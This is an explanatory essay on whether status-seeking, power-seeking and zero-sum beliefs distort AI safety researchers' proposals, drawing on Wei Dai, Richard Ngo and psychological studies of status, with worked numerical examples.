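# Status-seeking and zero-sum motives behind proposals for AI safety and the long-term future

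## What do status, power and zero-sum competition mean here?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of it. People do this work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and grantmaking foundations, and much of what they produce is proposals for training methods, laws, research programmes and treaties. They generally present these proposals as ways to protect everyone, and they may well mean it. But people also like admiration and influence, and this could affect which proposals they think up, believe in and defend.

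A researcher with money for one more year might have two projects to choose from. She could write up and promote an ambitious new plan for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. She hopes the plan will work even for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. If it catches on, it will carry her name, and she will probably get talks, a team and a good deal of attention. Or she could spend the year looking for the assumptions that fail in other people's published plans. If she finds one, a handful of colleagues will learn that something they had hoped for doesn't work, and almost nobody else will hear about it.

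She roughly estimates that the two projects would do about equal good. The next morning, the new plan looks somewhat better to her. She may have thought of a fresh argument for it, or the prospect of attention may have swayed her without her noticing. How often are people who are trying to save the world swayed this way, and does it lead them to worse plans?

Similar choices arise outside technical research. Some campaigners want a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes protests that ask chief executives to commit to a pause on condition that everyone else does too. Others want their own country or company to reach AGI first, a position that *Against Racing to AGI* argues against. Many of these positions draw on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.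 Many of the people involved have ties to effective altruism, which tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good. Stein (2024) points out that effective altruism is both a philosophical position and a movement, and that its followers share no single account of what it is. As a movement, it has jobs to offer and figures whom members look up to, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders. Wiblin (2026) reports that MacAskill has lately worked on how to get the world safely through the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.

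Some insiders already worry about these motives. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a Forethought interview, the computer engineer Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to AI safety, discusses how status games distort moral decisions about AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo complains in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, that effective altruists and people in related intellectual communities dislike thinking about how incentives and power skew their own judgement. He admits he made the same mistake when accepting a job.

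### Status and the things people mistake for it

The word "status" has caused confusion before on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in clear reasoning and AI. *The many faces of status*, a post there, counted 316 uses of the word, compared with 164 of "many worlds", one of the forum's favourite topics. The post looked for an agreed definition that didn't use the word itself and found none.

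The psychology paper *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because that person seems useful to them. Voluntary deference means going along with someone's wishes and suggestions without being threatened. People might excuse the person from certain duties or give them first call on something scarce. Anderson and colleagues describe status as a kind of trade. For example, someone who has a speech to give admires a colleague who speaks well, shows it, and defers to her a little in the hope of getting advice. Skill alone therefore earns little status, because the skilled person also has to seem willing to use it to help others.

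A person can gain status just by seeming knowledgeable. A confident man who knows very little can enjoy a lot of status until somebody finds him out, which may take a long time when the questions are about the far future or machines that nobody has built yet.

Status also depends on the group. The same woman can have high status at work and low status in her family, and athletic ability brings more status in a sports team than among engineers. If the researcher spends her year finding flaws, the public will ignore her, but she might gain high status among forty specialists who value that work. The visible project brings more status only if she cares about the opinion of the people who will see it.

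Power, unlike status, is the ability to influence others by controlling resources or punishments, whether or not they respect you. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and whose subordinates obey him but think little of him. A retired scientist with no budget has status without power if colleagues still defer to his opinion of a project. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, likewise distinguish control over valued resources from respect in other people's eyes. They also observe that a higher formal rank in an organisation can bring more of both, which makes the two hard to separate in practice. For example, applicants who praise a grantmaker's judgement may admire it or may want the grant, and they may not know which themselves.

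Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, distinguish two ways of reaching high rank: prestige, which others grant to someone for skill or knowledge, and dominance, which someone gets by making others afraid. Their example of dominance is Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980 with fits of temper and humiliation, and would remind employees who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Their example of prestige is Warren Buffett. He gets his way too, but executives travel to Nebraska to ask for his advice. Cheng and colleagues treat prestige and dominance as strategies available to anyone, not as types of person. A schoolteacher, for example, may frighten some pupils and have the sincere respect of others. People can also dominate others without holding an office or controlling a budget, as school bullies do.

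Evolutionary psychologists often count both prestige and dominance as kinds of status, but Anderson and colleagues use "status" to mean only prestige. They exclude dominance because it rests on forced compliance. Their narrower usage suits a discussion of altruists better, since someone with a plan to save the world usually hopes to persuade people rather than scare them into obedience. People can earn this kind of respect through generosity as well as skill. Some researchers even list virtue as a separate route to status, according to *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status*, because a person can gain high standing by behaving better than the norms require. That route is readily available to people whose occupation is doing good.

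Wealth and belonging are easier to distinguish from status. Anderson and colleagues cite a university research group in which status depended on technical skill, not income. Where money does bring respect, it depends on having more than others, so a rich person gets no extra deference for it from someone equally rich. Belonging means acceptance and affection, and people can be very fond of a friend they don't look up to or a teammate whose suggestions they ignore.

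### Rank, respect and zero-sum contests

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* gives the example of a cake, where a bigger slice for your sister leaves less for you. Wealth and friendship need not be zero-sum, because people can make more of them.

Sources disagree about whether status is zero-sum, like the cake. Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, a 1979 book on improvised theatre that LessWrong writers often cite, compares status to a see-saw, on which one person rises only if another sinks. *The many faces of status* gives the counterexample of a mountaineer who reaches a difficult summit. People at home admire her for it when they hear the news, and none of them loses anyone's esteem.

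The see-saw and the mountaineer illustrate different quantities, rank and respect. If five people are ranked from first to fifth, anyone who moves up a place pushes somebody else down one, so rank within a single group is zero-sum by definition. Henderson, in *What Is Social Status*, quotes the economist Chaim Fershtman, who defines status as a ranking, and the see-saw is correct on that definition. The total amount of respect can grow, because all five people can come to think more highly of one another. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, imagine a scientific team that defers to its best theoretician when it needs hypotheses, to its best statistician when the data come in and to its best writer at the end, so that everyone has high standing and no one ranks above the rest. They add that such equality seems to be extraordinarily rare. The mountaineer took no respect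 from anyone else, though if climbers are ranked, she did move someone down.

So a lot depends on which quantity a person wants. Anderson and Hildreth distinguish an individualist attitude to status, which is wanting a high level of respect regardless of how much others get, from a competitive attitude, which is wanting more than others get. To a competitive person, respect is a positional good, something whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. The reputation of being *the* person who solved alignment is highly positional, because it is worth less when more people share the credit. A safe AI system is not positional in this way, because it protects you just as well if your neighbour has one too.

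Economists put a number on the attitude, the degree of positionality, usually running from 0 for someone who cares only about the absolute amount to 1 for someone who cares only about the comparison. Anderson and Hildreth derive it from a choice between two imaginary situations. In situation A your status is 5 on a seven-point scale and everyone else's averages 6. In situation B yours is 4.5 and theirs is 4. Going from A to B costs you a little respect and puts you ahead of the others. If you find the two exactly equally attractive, your degree of positionality is

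γ = ln(your status in B ÷ your status in A) ÷ ln(others' status in B ÷ others' status in A)

which comes to ln(0.9) ÷ ln(0.667), or about 0.26. Anyone who clearly prefers B has a higher number than that. The formula amounts to assuming that people value their own status divided by the others' average raised to the power γ. At γ = 0 the other people drop out of the sum, and at γ = 1 only the ratio counts, with the odd consequence that doubling everyone's respect would please nobody. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive, but people could want status badly and still score close to zero on this scale.

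Even a very competitive person need not compete with everyone. Magee and Galinsky define a hierarchy as a rank order of individuals or groups on a dimension that people value. People value many dimensions and usually belong to several hierarchies at once. An AI safety researcher may have an employer, an academic field, an online forum and a family, all of which value different things. The researcher can rank high in one and low in another. People can also found new groups, so the number of first places isn't fixed. But groups can compete with each other for rank too, and high rank in one group may not make up for low rank in another that the person cares about more.

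Calling a contest zero-sum describes the stakes between the contestants. Whether everyone else gains or loses depends on what the contestants do to win. Two laboratories racing to publish the first vaccine for a disease are in a zero-sum fight over the credit for being first, but patients may benefit greatly. A fierce competition to find the most holes in alignment plans might also do a lot of good. But two companies racing to release a product may both skip the tests, in which case customers lose whoever wins. *Against Racing to AGI* makes a similar argument about AI, that a race would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and would undermine the prospects of technical safety research.

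### Wanting to win, believing others must lose, and rising anyway

Wanting to outrank others is easy to confuse with believing that the world is zero-sum, or with doing something that happens to raise one's rank, but each can occur without the others.

A status motive is a wish for status that helps cause what someone does or believes, whether or not the person is aware of it. If the researcher wants, more than she would admit, to be the most admired person in her field, her status motive is competitive. She can have this motive without believing that one person's gain must be another's loss. She may think that safe AI would make everybody better off, that other people's plans are good and that there is enough money for all of them, and still feel a little envious when a colleague gets the keynote.

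Suppose instead that she has no such wish but thinks the total funding for AI safety is fixed. She then sees every grant to a rival plan as money taken from her own, and she may attack the rival for that reason alone. In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) define a zero-sum belief as the conviction that one party's gains inevitably come at other parties' expense, regardless of how resources are actually distributed. Such a belief can be a general outlook on life, which surveys measure with statements like "The successes of some people are usually the failures of others," from *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*. It can also concern a single area, such as trade, exam grades or status itself. Her belief about funding might be true if a single foundation with a set budget pays for everything, or false if a good rival plan would attract new donors.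 Davidai and Tepper stress that many real situations mix zero-sum and cooperative elements, and that people act on the situation they believe they are in.

Finally, suppose that she neither wants to outrank anyone nor thinks that others must lose for her to gain. She publishes the plan because she has good reason to expect it to work, it does work, and she becomes famous. Her rank rises as much as a status-seeker's would have. This is what we should expect if, as Anderson and colleagues argue, people give status to those who seem able and willing to help them, since someone who is sincerely trying to help will often seem so. The plan, the talks and the fame fit a vain researcher about as well as a selfless one, so an onlooker can infer very little about her motives from her rise alone.

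## How could a wish for status distort sincere attempts to do good?

Suppose a researcher sincerely wants AI to go well and also wants to be admired. Wei Dai argues that this ordinary mixture of motives can lead to harmful plans even if nobody lies or grabs power.

Dai starts from the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. He doesn't know how true it is, and says his family history is part of the reason he thinks about it so often. But he believes that people trying to do good have caused more harm in total than one might naively expect. Two familiar explanations are that power corrupts, and that some supposed altruists wanted power all along and used altruism as an excuse. He thinks these don't explain all of it.

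### Credit comes before results

Almost everyone wants status, including altruists, and people often give it to them for trying to do good, before all the consequences are known. The founder of a chain of clinics may win an award the year they open, while a study of whether they helped anyone appears six years later, if at all. So altruists who care about status, knowingly or not, want to appear to do good as well as to do it.

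Most of the time the same actions both earn status and do good. Dai thinks the two goals call for different actions when it comes to risk, especially the risk that a plan will do serious harm. If the researcher fully admits such a risk, she often has to admit that her plan does less good on average than it appears to, and people may then admire her less. She therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the risk or play it down. She may also play it down to herself, so that she never notices she is hiding anything.

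Dai sees no good way for people to withhold admiration until the results are in, because people need some reward to keep going and influence to get anything done. The researcher can't test her alignment plan without a team, computers and someone at an AI company who will listen to her, and she will get none of these unless people think well of her now. If the plan concerns the next century, she will die before anyone knows whether she deserved the admiration.

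Candour can also hurt a project's reputation. One effective altruist told Dai that they had mostly come to regret asking in public for criticism of their own projects, and thought that others probably had too. So few people do this that readers take the request as a sign that the project is unusually risky, rather than unusually carefully checked.

Dai gave no historical cases for this argument, remarking only that readers could probably think of some recent ones. He describes a temptation, but we can't tell from his argument alone how often people give in to it or how much damage they do.

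### How much vanity does it take?

Invented scores can illustrate the researcher's temptation. Each of her two projects gets one score for the good it will do on average and another for the credit she will get in the next few years. Plan A, the ambitious new alignment scheme, scores −1 for good, so it is slightly harmful on average, and 10 for credit. Plan B, the year of looking for flaws in other people's plans, scores 4 for good and 2 for credit. She puts weight w on credit, from 0 if she doesn't care about it to 1 if she cares about nothing else, and weight 1 − w on doing good.

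Plan A: −1 × (1 − w) + 10w = −1 + 11w

Plan B: 4 × (1 − w) + 2w = 4 − 2w

The two are equal when 13w = 5, which makes w about 0.38. Above that, she picks plan A, the plan that does harm. At w = 0.4, for example, she picks it even though she gives the world one and a half times the weight she gives her own reputation.

In general, she chooses the plan that brings more credit once w exceeds g ÷ (g + c), where g is how much more good the other plan does and c is how much more credit this one brings. Here g is 5 and c is 8. If plan A did 3.5 units of good instead of −1, g would be only 0.5, and a weight of about 0.06 would be enough to change her choice. So a faint wish for credit can decide between two plans that are almost equally good, but then the wrong choice loses little good. Only a strong wish would make her give up a lot of good. If she thinks the two plans would do equal good, as she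 roughly did at first, any wish for credit decides her choice.

That is fairly reassuring only if she estimates the good correctly. Suppose plan A's score of −1 is an average of a 90% chance of doing 5 units of good and a 10% chance of a disaster that does 55 units of harm. She would rather not think about the disaster, and over a few months she convinces herself that its chance is only one in fifty. She now estimates that the plan does 3.8 units of good, so a weight on credit of just over 0.02 is enough to make her choose it. If she lowers her estimate of the chance of disaster below one in sixty, plan A looks better than plan B even with no weight on credit. She can then examine her motives, find only concern for the world, and still choose the harmful plan.

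A wish for status can move a person's estimate of how risky an AGI project is a long way without her noticing any conflict with the facts, because there is so little evidence. An engineer who told herself that one bridge in sixty collapses, when the true figure was one in ten, would soon see more collapses than she expected, but nobody has a record of past AGI projects to check an estimate against.

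The wish for credit can also push her towards the better plan. Among specialists who prize the discovery of flaws, plan B might bring her 12 units of credit and plan A only 10, so she would choose plan B no matter how vain she was. Dai describes himself in a similar way. He once explained that his criticism of a prominent figure in AI safety didn't mean the man cared too much about status, since Dai probably cared just as much. Dai thought the difference was that the other man was also playing a game that rewards people for heroically saving the world, or appearing to, while his own game rewarded careful philosophical reasoning.

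### A mind that doesn't know its own aims

In the calculation, the researcher's concern for the world is real but competes with a second motive. Dai had earlier described a bleaker possibility, in which the wish for status produces the concern for the world. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), he imagined a simple creature whose mind has two parts, a master and a slave, which represent the unconscious and conscious parts of a human mind. The master wants health, sex, status and power, but only the slave directly controls what the creature does and says. The slave wants pleasure and freedom from pain, so the master steers it by giving it pleasure or pain. It also steers the slave by changing what the slave values for its own sake, and the slave normally does not know about any of this.

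In Dai's example, the master makes the slave obsessed with number theory as a way to win status as a mathematician. One day the mathematician has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that politics and philanthropy are what matter. This feels like moral growth, and even honest self-examination would not reveal another motive, but the master has just found a better route to status and power. Dai later said he had been thinking of Bertrand Russell, and that he had since become much more sympathetic to people who leave their old interests for social causes.

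The model also offers an unusual explanation of how power corrupts. Before the creature has power, it can sincerely say that it wants power only for altruistic reasons, because its conscious part controls what it says and has no access to any other motives. Once it has power and feels secure, the altruism often disappears. A politician who betrays the cause after winning office may therefore have been sincere during the campaign.

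Dai meant the model partly as a puzzle for people who hoped to work out what humans really want and put it in a consistent form, perhaps as goals for an AI. They would have to decide whether to record the master's wants, the slave's, or some compromise. If the master's wants are the real ones, altruism is just a means to status. The slave's wants change over time, so a record of them would depend on when it was made.

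Readers of *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* raised several objections. One said that far too few people win status through mathematics to explain how much talent goes into it, so a master that wanted status would choose something else. This reader thought such obsessions were misfirings of a general human tendency to throw ourselves into whatever our society encourages. Another complained that the model replaces one little person in the head with two and so explains nothing. A third suggested that we are slaves with dead masters, meaning that evolution gave us our drives but nothing in the mind now uses them to carry out a plan.

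Perhaps a researcher came to care about the world because people praised her for it, but no hidden desire for status guides her now. That is easier to believe than the idea that such a desire still guides her, which would require unconscious planning sophisticated enough to time a career change. It also leaves more room for lasting altruism. Her concern might well survive after the praise stops, because no unconscious process would be there to remove it.

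Dai himself came to suspect that the model was too bleak. He thought the truth might be closer to shard theory, a hypothesis that a person's values consist of many separate drives that different situations set off. Altruism would then be a real drive, but one set off only or mainly when other people's good opinion is at stake. He also pointed out that some altruism must be real, because if everybody were selfish, nobody would have any reason to believe anybody else's show of kindness.

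But Dai still thought that few people might act on it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Such people would search hard for flaws in their own supposedly altruistic plans, give up power they had taken for a temporary purpose, and refuse a gamble that was good for them and bad for the world, even if nobody else could see it. Someone offered Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who urged doctors to wash their hands, as an example of real altruism. Dai wasn't persuaded, because Semmelweis had good evidence and could reasonably have expected to convince the medical establishment and win great status. In Dai's view, he was unlucky. Dai accepted two other examples as altruism, at least at first glance. His treatment of Semmelweis shows how easily one can find a selfish reading of a good deed, and it leaves open whether anything could count against such readings.

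This left Dai asking how to reliably do good through people who are not reliably interested in doing good, a practical question he doesn't see many people trying to answer. He means people who strongly want to do things that look good to others, but feel much less drive to find flaws that will show up only in the long run or that the people they want to impress will never understand. Dai has since written that morality is in large part a status game.

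The 2009 model drew largely on the economist Robin Hanson, who later set out the general view of hidden motives in *The elephant in the brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler. Simler and Hanson argue that our brains serve our self-interest while trying hard not to let us appear selfish. In a passage that Eliason quotes in his notes on the book, they add that our brains often keep our conscious minds in the dark, because an ugly motive is easier to hide if you don't know you have it. On their account, self-deception is a strategy. Someone who sincerely believes she has no interest in fame will deny it more convincingly than someone who is lying.

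One of their examples is medicine. Expensive medical care heals people, but they think it is also an adult version of kissing a child's bruise, in which the patient gets a show of support and the people who provide it hope for a little loyalty in return. The hidden motive doesn't stop the treatment from working. Similarly, an alignment plan that somebody thought up to win admiration might still be a good plan.

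Simler and Hanson hold that our own motives are the most important thing we deceive ourselves about. Dai's argument about risk needs a different kind of self-deception, in which the researcher misjudges how likely plan A is to end in disaster. Being wrong about why she likes the plan does not in itself make it worse. But the two mistakes may go together, since someone who is sure that her motives are pure has less reason to recheck her estimates.

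### Cover, bias and selection

When people say that altruists are "really" after status, they may mean that the altruism hides ambition, that ambition distorts sincere altruism, or that ambitious people and attractive plans gain influence without anyone intending it. These claims need quite different evidence.

The strongest claim about someone's motives is that their altruism is a cover for seeking status. The cover might be deliberate, as with a swindler who founds a charity, or unconscious, as in the master-slave model. Either way, the person's concern for others does not motivate them by itself. If the better of two plans brought them no credit, and nobody would ever find out which they chose, they would have no motive to choose it. This is surely true of some people, but as a claim about altruists in general it conflicts with Dai's own point that the pretence works only because some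 of the altruism is real.

The claim that a wish for status distorts sincere altruism requires only that people place a weight between 0 and 1 on getting credit, or that they slightly underestimate a risk. It also fits people who keep their commitments for years and then drift. Dai advises scepticism even towards someone who is totally sincere about doing the most good, because her commitment may not last once the people around her start to admire something else.

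He has given a small example from his own life. For years he argued against the idea that decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, was the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety. Looking back, he thinks that perhaps he didn't argue hard enough, because the idea benefited him. He already had an interest in decision theory and ideas about it, and a community was telling him that they were centrally important. If he is right about himself, he sincerely said what he believed, but a little less forcefully than he should have.

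People who think the cure is to stop playing status games altogether can still be playing one while they look down on everyone else's. *Status Is The Game Of The Losers' Bracket*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that such games are mostly for people who can't compete for the real prizes, and that the winners focus on the work itself. Its author also says he could never be seen at EA Global, effective altruism's main networking event, because it would be "super cringe." Commenters pointed out that the people he admires would go if it was worth their time and wouldn't worry about how it looked. Another commenter, who had avoided academia and the corporate ladder, admitted to still playing status games, but more interesting ones that might do more good.

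Selection can give a bad plan a sincere advocate even if nobody's wish for status affects their judgement. Suppose twenty people independently assess a plan whose true value is −1. They are all honest and care only about the world, but the question is hard, and their estimates are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the most optimistic person will put the plan's value at about +2.7. If any of them can go ahead alone, she will, and she will also be the plan's most eloquent defender. Effective altruists call this the unilateralist's curse. An onlooker might think she is pushing a bad idea out of vanity, when she only made the largest honest mistake in its favour.

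Selection can act on people as well as on plans. Someone who recruited for effective altruism describes trying to warn colleagues and superiors that the work might be ineffective or even harmful, and says they mostly dismissed the warning. Recruiters who developed such doubts tended to leave, and more enthusiastic people replaced them. There was plenty of money to pay people to do this work, but none for evaluating or criticising its effects. This is a single account by someone on the losing side of the argument. If it is accurate, the organisation grew steadily more confident without anyone in it having to change their mind.

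Ambition can spread through a movement because the people who seek out podcasts, grants and directorships want attention and influence more, on average, than those who don't, and they have more say in which plans everyone hears about. Attractive plans also have an advantage over criticism of them. A donor can understand a proposal to solve alignment in one evening, but a list of a proposal's doubtful assumptions takes longer to work through and is less enjoyable to read.

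Like this account of selection, Richard Ngo's argument about power doesn't depend on people's private motives. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, he calls the AI safety community structurally power-seeking, meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power." He says this doesn't make its members selfish or power-hungry, or their strategies wrong, since nobody can get anything done without seeking some power.

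Any member of the community would recognise most of his examples, which include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and recruiting university and even high-school students. People in the community favour job and grant applicants who worry about AI risk. They also try to prevent the release of some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and to control which values AI systems acquire. Each of these has a respectable purpose. For instance, a foundation that wants good safety research will naturally prefer applicants who think safety matters. But after ten years of such grants, people who share the foundation's views will hold more of the jobs that let them influence AI, whether or not anybody wanted that influence for its own sake.

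Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do, for three reasons. First, its members are unusually consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Getting power looks like an obvious step to someone who works backwards from the result she wants, but people who think mainly in terms of duties or good character may find it distasteful. Second, the community's members feel unusual urgency and responsibility, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late and believe that somebody needs a central plan. Third, the community focuses on elites with similar motivations. Ngo attributes this focus partly to the community being newer than, say, environmentalism, partly to the risks being abstract, and partly to the lasting influence of whoever happened to start it.

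These reasons are plausible, but Ngo doesn't measure how much other movements seek power, so the comparison rests on his own impression. He also says that most big companies, and AGI companies especially, are strongly power-seeking in the same structural sense. Ngo is also writing about power rather than status, which is Dai's subject. A community could gain control over a lot of money and policy while losing status with outsiders, which is roughly the danger Ngo has in mind when he warns of a backlash.

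He later added that if you believe it's your job to *ensure* that AI goes well, you will be inclined to control other people, because otherwise they might be unreasonable enough to spoil your plan. When they resist, you worry more and try to gain more control. He thought this might matter most in practice. Even a researcher with no interest in admiration could get caught in this loop just by taking her responsibility too seriously.

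## How much do people want status, and do they want it at others' expense?

Dai's argument about status depends on people caring about being admired, but Ngo's argument about power doesn't. In the example of the two plans, the researcher had to put a weight of about 0.38 on credit before she would knowingly choose the harmful one. Whether real people care that much about credit is hard to measure directly. Psychologists have mostly studied two simpler questions, whether nearly everyone wants respect and whether people want a lot of it or just more than others get.

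### Does nearly everyone want respect?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the wish for status is a basic part of human nature. Abraham Maslow wrote that people have an innate desire for reputation and prestige. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan left status off their list of basic needs, and Mark Leary and Kennon Sheldon suspected that people seek it mainly to be liked and accepted. Anderson and colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2015 by reviewing studies from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields.

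They counted a motive as fundamental only if it met four conditions. Satisfying it has to affect people's health and happiness in the long run, not just their mood for a short time. It has to drive many kinds of behaviour. People have to want the thing for its own sake, so a craving for ice cream doesn't count, because it is a form of hunger. And the motive has to appear in both sexes and across ages, personalities and cultures, though its strength can vary from person to person.

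A lot of evidence links status to happiness. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with one standard deviation more status reported about 0.45 standard deviations more well-being on average. In a study that followed business students into the workforce, those who gained status in the move became happier and those who lost it became less happy. Using data on more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, Louis Tay and Ed Diener found that feeling respected predicted people's long-term feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need they examined.

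People with low status also tend to have worse health. In one study, Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop a respiratory infection.

People react strongly when others might think less of them. A meta-analysis of 208 studies compared how much cortisol, a stress hormone, people produce in unpleasant situations. Tasks that others could watch and judge, such as mental arithmetic in front of an audience, produced more than three times the response of a hard test in private or bursts of loud noise.

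Leary and Sheldon's explanation was a serious rival because people often like those they respect, but Leary himself supplied some of the best evidence against it. He and two colleagues gave participants false reports of how many people in their group had picked them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. More votes for leader raised participants' self-esteem even after the researchers took account of how accepted they felt. People also protect their standing in ways that may make others like them less. For example, they avoid asking for help, though asking can make others like them more.

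Deci, Ryan and others could point to studies in which people who achieved "extrinsic" goals were hardly any happier. Anderson and colleagues replied that these studies lumped status together with money, power and good looks, and so could have hidden a benefit from status alone. This is a fair objection to the studies, but it isn't evidence for Anderson and colleagues' own view.

Much of the evidence in the review is correlational, which is a serious weakness when the outcome is happiness or health, because either may affect status. Cheerful people may win respect more easily, and someone with a long illness may lose her job and her place in local life. Most of the health research also asked people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder of community standing, and a depressed person may choose a low rung whatever her neighbours think of her. The link remained in every study that adjusted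 for income or habits such as smoking, but those adjustments don't rule out these explanations.

Experiments can test whether status causes well-being, but only over short periods. In one, researchers asked people to imagine talking to someone with either very high or very low standing. Those who felt higher in status as a result then reported greater well-being. So status, or at least a feeling of it, can cause happiness. But a change of mood in the laboratory doesn't show the lasting effects that Anderson and colleagues required.

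What people will give up for status is better evidence that they want it than whether it is good for them. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would forgo a pay rise for a grander job title, and file clerks preferred the title "data storage specialist" to a raise. In experiments in five countries, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler found that people would sacrifice money for applause, though the amount varied by country.

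These findings suggest that the wish for status is neither rare nor trivial. But the office workers and the people who paid for applause were weighing respect against money, and the researcher with two plans might be much less willing to trade away other people's welfare for it.

Success may also make people want status more. Blader and Chen told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more than the others about whether their opponent showed them respect. Among professional baseball players who lost a salary hearing, the stars' performance suffered most. If altruists respond the same way, a researcher could care more about credit after her first famous paper, and a movement's most influential people would be the ones who most fear losing respect.

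Not everyone wants to be at the top. In one laboratory task group, 88% of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank, but when researchers asked people about groups they already belonged to, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues think that people generally choose a lower rank because they believe the group expects it of them. They also suggest that people with little chance of high status may come to want it less to protect themselves. They found no consistent difference between men and women, and acknowledge that there is little cross-cultural evidence.

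The desire for power seems less universal than the desire for status. Psychologists treat it mainly as a trait that varies between people, some of whom avoid power. So if you know nothing about the founder of a new AI safety group, it is safer to guess that they would enjoy admiration than that they want control.

### Do people want more respect than others get?

The psychologists Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif described a company whose vice presidents started with identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. Then one moved to a two-pen set, and within four days all of them had worked their way up to three pens, which left them equal again.

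Anderson and Hildreth looked for this kind of rivalry in a laboratory experiment with 226 undergraduates in groups of five. Each student filled in a personality questionnaire, saw fake summaries of the other members' scores and rated everybody's status, believing that the ratings would help decide who led the group in a later exercise. The experimenters then showed each student invented ratings on a seven-point scale, with either a 4 or a 6 for the student and either a 4 or a 6 for the other members. Finally, the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, which the experimenters combined into one measure of well-being.

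Students felt better when their own status was high and when other people's was low. Each effect explained roughly 6 or 7% of the variation in well-being, and neither was likely to be due to chance (p < .001 for the effect of others' status). If students had cared only about their own level of respect, other people's status would not have affected how they felt.

A more direct test compares students who had a 6 when everyone else had a 4 with students who had a 6 when everyone else did too. The first group felt better, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051), so it would be weak evidence on its own.

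Anderson and Hildreth also found that students who heard that everyone in their group had a 6 were no happier than students who heard that everyone had a 4 (p = .808). They concluded that the students did not care at all about the absolute level of respect, but I think that goes too far.

Only about 110 students were in these two conditions, too few to rule out a modest effect. The promise of a leadership role also encouraged rivalry. A student with a 6 among 6s has no better chance of leading than one with a 4 among 4s, so students who only wanted to lead the exercise would have produced the same pattern.

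Their second study directly asked 715 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After an explanation of what status meant, each person chose between two situations. In situation A, your status is 5 and everyone else's averages 6. In situation B, everyone else's averages 4, and yours is one of seven values. Each person saw only one version of B, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

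| Your status in B | Degree of positionality if you find A and B equally attractive | Share who preferred B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

Nearly two-thirds of the people offered 4.5 points of respect in B chose it, giving up half a point to be ahead of the others. About a quarter still chose B when it meant giving up a third of their status.

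The degree of positionality also has a fairly intuitive meaning, which Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, explain for income. Write x for what you have and m for what others have on average. The valuation behind the formula for the degree of positionality, γ, then splits into two factors:

x^(1 − γ) × (x ÷ m)^γ

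The left-hand factor stands for what you have and the right-hand factor for how it compares. If x rises slightly while m stays the same, a fraction γ of your gain comes from the comparison and the rest from having more.

In their model, Anderson and Hildreth estimated that an average of 52% of the benefit of a small rise in status comes from gaining on other people (95% confidence interval 48% to 56%). When they asked people which situation would make them happier, instead of which one they preferred, the average was 56%.

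These averages hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of people preferred A, where everyone else ranked above them, even when B offered them the same status. They may have been generous or careless. Another 27% would give up a third of their status to get ahead. The average of 0.52 comes from scoring the first group as 0 and the second as 1, so the second group contributes 0.27, more than half of the total.

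Narcissists and men were no more likely than other people to prefer the competitive option. People who said they wanted status more were somewhat more likely to choose it, but not reliably more likely to think it would make them happier. Even the result for choices is uncertain, because it is reported as significant in the text of the paper's supplement but not in the table there. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that people of all kinds are competitive about status, but answers varied widely, and the personality tests failed to predict who gave which.

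Earlier studies by Tyler and Blader in 2002, and by Anderson and three other colleagues in 2012, found instead that people wanted respect without wanting to outrank others. Anderson and Hildreth object that Tyler and Blader relied on stand-ins for status, such as performance in school, and that the 2012 studies measured the rank people felt obliged to take rather than the rank they wanted. Yet the 2015 review used the 2012 studies as evidence of what people prefer, including the finding that 88% wanted one of the top two ranks. So the earlier findings probably deserve more weight than Anderson and Hildreth give them.

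### Are people more competitive about respect than about money?

Economists were asking people to choose between imaginary worlds well before Anderson and Hildreth did. Harvard Magazine describes a survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway of 257 staff, faculty and students at a school of public health. Respondents chose between having twice as much as other people and having double that amount but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. According to Alpizar and colleagues, the respondents cared most about relative position for their own attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

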